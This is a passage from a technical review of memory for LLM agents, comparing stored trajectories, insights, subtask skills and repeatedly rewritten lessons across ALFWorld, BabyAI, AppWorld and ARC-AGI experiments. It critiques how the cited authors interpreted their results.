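
In ALFWorld, when the store was built from task B alone, trajectories were much better than insights, because a record of the same kind of task shows every step. Adding runs of task A to the store removed that advantage. The agent still did 17 points better with trajectories than with no memory, but this benefit was about a third smaller than before. In BabyAI, the agent did three points worse with the mixed store of trajectories than with no memory.

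To find where the losses came from, Hu and colleagues divided the test tasks into easy cases, which the agent had solved without memory, and hard cases, which it had failed. ALFWorld's task B had 54 easy cases and 46 hard ones. Adding task A's trajectories changed success by +4.6 points on the easy cases and −26.1 on the hard ones, which together give the overall change:

0.54 × 4.6 + 0.46 × (−26.1) ≈ −9.5.

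Hu and colleagues conclude that negative transfer mainly harms the hard cases, and the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes the pattern the same way. But the agent had solved none of the hard cases without memory, so memory could not make it do worse than that. The 26-point drop means that memory helped less. Memory could make the agent do worse than having none only on the easy cases, and the trajectories from task A did not add to the harm there.

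When the agent learned the two tasks in the opposite order, forward transfer differed little between trajectories and insights. It was −0.5 points with trajectories and −2.5 with insights in ALFWorld, and +7.0 and +7.5 in BabyAI. A run that washes a bowl and then puts it in the fridge still shows how to put a bowl in the fridge, but includes one needless step. The invented notes apps have the same asymmetry, since following the other app's tip does less harm in app A than in app B.

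### The missing cleaning step

In one of the failed runs, the task was to put a clean bowl in the fridge. The program retrieved a trajectory from task A in which the agent had handled a bowl successfully without needing to wash it. The agent found a bowl on the dining table, reasoned that it was probably clean because the table was "a clean surface", put it in the fridge and failed. An agent with only task B's trajectories washed the bowl first, and so did an agent with insights from both tasks.

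In the pair model, the trajectory's condition is that nobody asked for a clean object. The record doesn't state this condition because the word "clean" never came up. A search by shared words finds "put", "bowl" and "fridge" in both tasks, so it ranks the record highly. The program retrieved only this record, so the agent had no other record to contradict it. This is misapplied guidance, and the agent even gave a reason for following it.

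In another run, the agent had to clean a cloth. When it was given a trajectory from task A, it took a towel to a sink, looked for soap, put the towel in the sink, picked it up again and never gave the command to clean it. When it was given insights instead, it was told that the clean command works only when the agent is at the sink, and it succeeded. That insight gives an exact action and a condition for it, but it is still general because it leaves out the object and the room, which make no difference here.

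Zhu and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the ScienceWorld agent that followed a procedure with the opposite goal. They see concrete procedures as both helpful and dangerous because an agent can execute them. Kim and colleagues' coding agents likewise gained a little more from insights than from trajectories when the memories came from other benchmarks.

### Separate insights and crowded searches

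Hu and colleagues next kept the insights but changed how the program stored and searched them. The bundled design stores all the insights from one run as a single item, which the program finds by the run's instruction. The separate design stores each insight individually under a short description of when to use it, and the program retrieves the best three from any runs. A third design also stores insights separately but searches again every four steps. Each search returns about three insights in all three designs, so the amount of text is similar.

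Each cell below gives success on the later task with a store from that task only, and then with a store from both:

| Later task, after the earlier one | No memory | Bundled | Separate | Separate, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: clean and put, after put | 54% | 65.5 → 72.0 | 55.0 → 53.0 | 79.5 → 78.0 |
| ALFWorld: put, after clean and put | 95% | 97.0 → 94.5 | 96.5 → 97.0 | 99.0 → 98.5 |
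| BabyAI: find, after mixed | 49% | 46.0 → 55.0 | 32.0 → 47.0 | 48.0 → 45.5 |
| BabyAI: mixed, after find | 70% | 65.5 → 73.0 | 75.5 → 74.5 | 70.0 → 77.5 |

Separate insights produced the largest forward transfer in BabyAI, +15.0 points, but a slightly negative transfer, −1.0, in the opposite order. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to how varied the stored insights are. The mixed tasks produce strategies that are distinguishable in retrieval, while the finding tasks repeatedly produce the same search strategy.

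The 15.0-point gain, however, starts from 32.0%, far below the success rate with no memory, and ends at 47.0%, still slightly below that rate and 8 points below the bundled design. In the opposite order, the design that lost a point ended at 74.5%, slightly above the bundled one. Anyone choosing between these two designs by forward transfer would have picked the one with the lower final success rate in both orders.

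The separate design also led to the most forgetting. After the agent moved on from BabyAI's mixed tasks to finding objects, its success rate on the mixed tasks fell from 75.5% to 65.5%. That rate stayed the same with bundled insights and rose by 3.0 points with repeated search. The old insights were still in the store, but they competed with hundreds of new ones about scanning rooms and trying the next door.

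A search that returns the k most similar tips counts near-identical copies separately, so the copies can push a different tip out of the results. Suppose that three runs in notes app A each leave a version of the tip to press Back, with similarities of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 to a request for a shopping list in app B. The correct tip, about the check mark, scores 0.84. A search for the best three returns Back three times, so the prompt contains only the wrong tip, which three sources appear to confirm. If the program merged the copies first, the check mark tip would rank second and the agent would at least see that the tips disagree.

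Hu and colleagues measured this crowding in a store built from the finding tasks alone. Over 80 test queries, the separate design filled 240 places in the agent's prompts with 13 different insights, and the same insight came first in 88% of the queries. The bundled design filled 80 places with 44 different bundles. But crowding cannot fully explain the poor results, because one insight also came first in 81% of queries on the mixed tasks, where separate storage worked well. The content of the repeated insight must also matter.

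Searching again during the task helped most when the agent needed different advice at different stages. On ALFWorld's cleaning task, using only insights stored from that task, repeated search reached 79.5% and a single search 55.0%. In one run, an agent that had to clean an egg retrieved advice to go to the sink once it was holding the object. The comparison does not isolate the effect of search frequency, because an agent that searches more often also behaves differently while learning and so stores different insights.

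All these results come from two environments, one pair of tasks in each, two runs per design, one model and one search method. Even if every test attempt counted as independent, the 95% interval for forward transfer in ALFWorld would run from about −18 to −1 points for trajectories and from −3 to +16 for insights. The case for caution about trajectories from a similar task is fairly good, but the finer ranking of storage designs could easily change with another pair of tasks.

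### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

In a larger experiment with 11 models, *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written from a whole task with skills written from a single subtask, such as logging in or collecting a list of songs. The tasks covered office work, data analysis and AppWorld, where the agent operates nine simulated apps by writing code and automatic tests check whether it changed the right data.

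Averaged over models and benchmarks, whole-task skills lowered success by 1.2 points when stored as text and by 4.1 when stored as program code. Subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. Whole-task skills hurt capable models too. On AppWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 68.1% to 58.0% with whole-task text skills and rose from 68.3% to 72.4% with subtask text skills.

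The two agents differed in more than their skills, because the one with subtask skills also planned its subtasks and searched the store before each one. Feng and colleagues therefore compared each agent with the same agent without skills. They also gave subtask skills to the agent that worked on whole tasks, and it did better with them than with its own skills on all three benchmarks.

Storing guidance in very small pieces may work no better than storing whole trajectories. *EmbodiExp* (2026), which studies agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, reports 58.3% success on 300 tasks when experience is stored by subgoal, 54.7% by single action and 54.0% by whole trajectory. Subgoals beat whole trajectories by only 13 tasks, which is modest support for a middle size.

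Feng and colleagues also propose a way to score a skill before anyone uses it. Let cⱼ be the cosine similarity between the skill and task j, out of N tasks. Then

specificity = Pr[maxⱼ cⱼ ≥ cos(tᵢ, tₖ)],

abstractness = exp(H(softmax(c/0.1))) / N,

utility = specificity × abstractness.

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks, tᵢ and tₖ, are to each other. The entropy H measures how evenly the skill's similarity is spread across the tasks. Abstractness is 1 if the skill is equally close to every task and approaches 1/N if it is close to only one of the N tasks. A vague skill that is far from every task has low specificity, and a skill about one particular playlist has low abstractness.

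The whole-task agent's success rate rose from 14.0% on tasks with the lowest-scoring skills to 24.5% on tasks with the highest-scoring ones, and the subtask agent's rose from 22.8% to 31.0%. Some of this increase could be because tasks that resemble many others are easier. But when Feng and colleagues split the same library at its median score, agents also did better with the upper half.

The score would not flag the tip to press Back. That tip is close to any request to save a note, in either app, and it would score the same if it were false. Utility in this sense measures how widely a skill seems relevant, and a tip that seems relevant in every app is dangerous if it is right in only one.

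### Too few tips and too many

The number of retrieved tips matters as well as their size. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) varied both on AppWorld, using a GPT-4.1 agent with tips from earlier runs on other tasks. The 168 test tasks were grouped into scenarios of three variants each, and a scenario counts as complete only if the agent succeeds at all three.

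| Tips written from | How the program chose them | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | – | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Whole tasks | Similarity of at least 0.5, three closest tasks only | 66.7% | 48.2% |
| Whole tasks | Similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2% | 57.1% |
| Whole tasks | Similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks | Similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8% | 57.1% |
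| Subtasks | Selection by a language model | 73.2% | 64.3% |

With tips from only the three closest tasks, the agent did 2.9 points worse than with no tips. Removing that limit brought success back to 70.2%, so three were apparently too few. Raising the similarity threshold, which admits fewer tips, improved success again to 72.0%, so some tips that passed the lower threshold were probably unhelpful. A fixed number suits neither a common task with many close matches nor a rare one with none. AutoGuide tested one to five guidelines per step and also got the best results in the middle of that range.

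Fang and colleagues say that the limit of three shut out relevant guidance. That explains why the agent did worse than without the limit, but not why it did worse than with no guidance. Perhaps the three nearest tasks covered only part of a harder one, and the agent neglected the rest, like the agent that never washed the bowl. Performance on the hardest tasks did fall most, from 54.0% to 46.0%. Chance is also a real possibility, since a difference of 2.9 points is only five tasks. It is also unclear how many tips the agent saw in the other settings, because according to one part of the method section, it always received five.

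The last two rows differ only in how the program chose among subtask tips. One used similarity search. In the other, the language model first worked out which app and kind of operation a task involved, then filtered and ranked the tips by those two criteria. With the language model's selection, the agent completed one fewer task than with similarity search but four more scenarios. Fang and colleagues suggest that similarity search returned different tips for different wordings of the same request, which made the agent less consistent.

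Their system also merges tips across apps. It replaces names with general terms, so that fetching a Spotify password becomes "Retrieve service account credentials". It then groups similar descriptions and has a language model combine their tips. This removes duplicates that would crowd the search results. It suits AppWorld, where the agent gets passwords for different apps through the same function. But "save a note in app A" and "save a note in app B" would both become "save a note". If their tips disagree, the program gives priority to those from successful runs, but that rule can't settle the disagreement here because both runs succeeded.

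### What repeated rewriting does to a lesson

When a program keeps merging new experience into old lessons, a language model rewrites its stored lessons many times. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that such lessons often improve at first and then get worse.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from summaries of 768 ALFWorld runs. The much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them over 200 rounds, reading six run summaries in each. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones, and 19 with no memory.

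After 20 rounds, the store of lessons still included the useful fact that an agent can clean or cool an object by standing at the sink or fridge, without putting the object inside. After 200 rounds, that fact was gone, and 21 of the 38 lessons were instructions to always light the target with the desk lamp while planning and fetching. This makes sense only when the task is to examine something under a lamp, which was true of 8 of the 48 test tasks. Rewriting had extended the lesson from lamp tasks to every task, and copies of it had displaced better lessons.

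GPT-5-nano is a weak editor, but stronger models had the same trouble. Zhang and colleagues let agents manage their own memory while solving a series of ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the puzzles without memory. With memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. The test had only 50 puzzles, and comparing the final score with the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the decline.

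Researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory. After ten rounds of updating its lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles, it solved 10 of them. Some of the drop would probably appear on any second attempt, because the researchers picked only puzzles the model had solved before. A fairer test used 33 puzzles and ten repeated runs. The model solved an average of 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten.

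To see which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see and do at each update:

| What happens at each update | Puzzles solved after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| The model can rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| It sees earlier lessons but can only add | 50.0% |
| It sees earlier lessons and can add or delete | 64.0% |
| It can only add, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0% |
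| The program keeps the solved examples and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model solved 38.6% of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but forbidding it gained only 6.8 points. Hiding the earlier lessons as well gained another 20, which suggests that rewriting did less harm than the influence of flawed early lessons on new ones. Hiding them did not help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time, so the cause may depend on how often the updates happen. Deleting lessons helped in both cases.

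### Why raw runs win in one experiment and lose in another

Zhang and colleagues also compared simply putting the records of earlier runs in the prompt with three published systems that distil lessons: ACE, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and Dynamic Cheatsheet.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | All run records | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 54% | 90% | 79% | 65% | 58% |
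| Claude Haiku 4.5, ALFWorld | 79% | 92% | 73% | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, AppWorld | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, AppWorld | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 64% |

Records were clearly better on ALFWorld. On AppWorld the results were mixed, and the records there were prose summaries, so they had lost some detail.

This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that trajectories transfer badly, but the agents received very different prompts. Zhang and colleagues put the whole collection in the prompt, so an agent that had to clean a bowl could see earlier runs that involved cleaning as well as runs that didn't. Hu and colleagues' agent saw only one trajectory. Its store held 200 runs of the cleaning task, but the search did not always return one of them.

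The test tasks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison also came from the same families as the stored runs. Hu and colleagues found that trajectories beat insights in that situation too, at least in ALFWorld, by 80.5% to 65.5%. After the agent had learned both tasks, trajectories were only one point behind insights in ALFWorld.

The lessons also differed. Zhang and colleagues report results on two ALFWorld tasks, placing an object and cleaning an object before placing it. Lessons distilled from one task increasingly misled an agent on the other as distillation continued. Hu and colleagues' insights helped on the same pair of tasks, but their program added each run's insights to the store without repeatedly rewriting the old ones. After 200 revisions, a lesson may have lost a condition, such as being at the sink, that it can keep when a model distils it only once from one run.

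Putting every record in the prompt avoids search errors, but it is expensive and eventually impossible for a phone with dozens of apps. Length alone may do little harm to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues padded the prompt with 3,200 other puzzles, about 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored only 2 to 4 points lower than with 400. But those puzzles came without solutions, so they didn't give the model a wrong procedure to follow, as records from other apps would. On the other hand, an agent in notes app B that saw runs from both notes apps could notice that they save notes differently, which a single retrieved record would not show.

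A store can also keep both the original examples and the lessons drawn from them. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between retaining solved examples and distilling them, the agents mostly retained them, and performed about as well with distillation switched off. Lee and colleagues instead give the agent short lessons with links to the original runs. In their text-based tests, when the agent opened a run, it revised a lesson 24% of the time and filled in a missing detail 14% of the time. The agent scored 8.3 points higher than on the same tasks with lessons alone when the record changed its plan, and 4.4 points higher when the record changed nothing. Because the agent chose when to open a record, the records may not account for the whole improvement.
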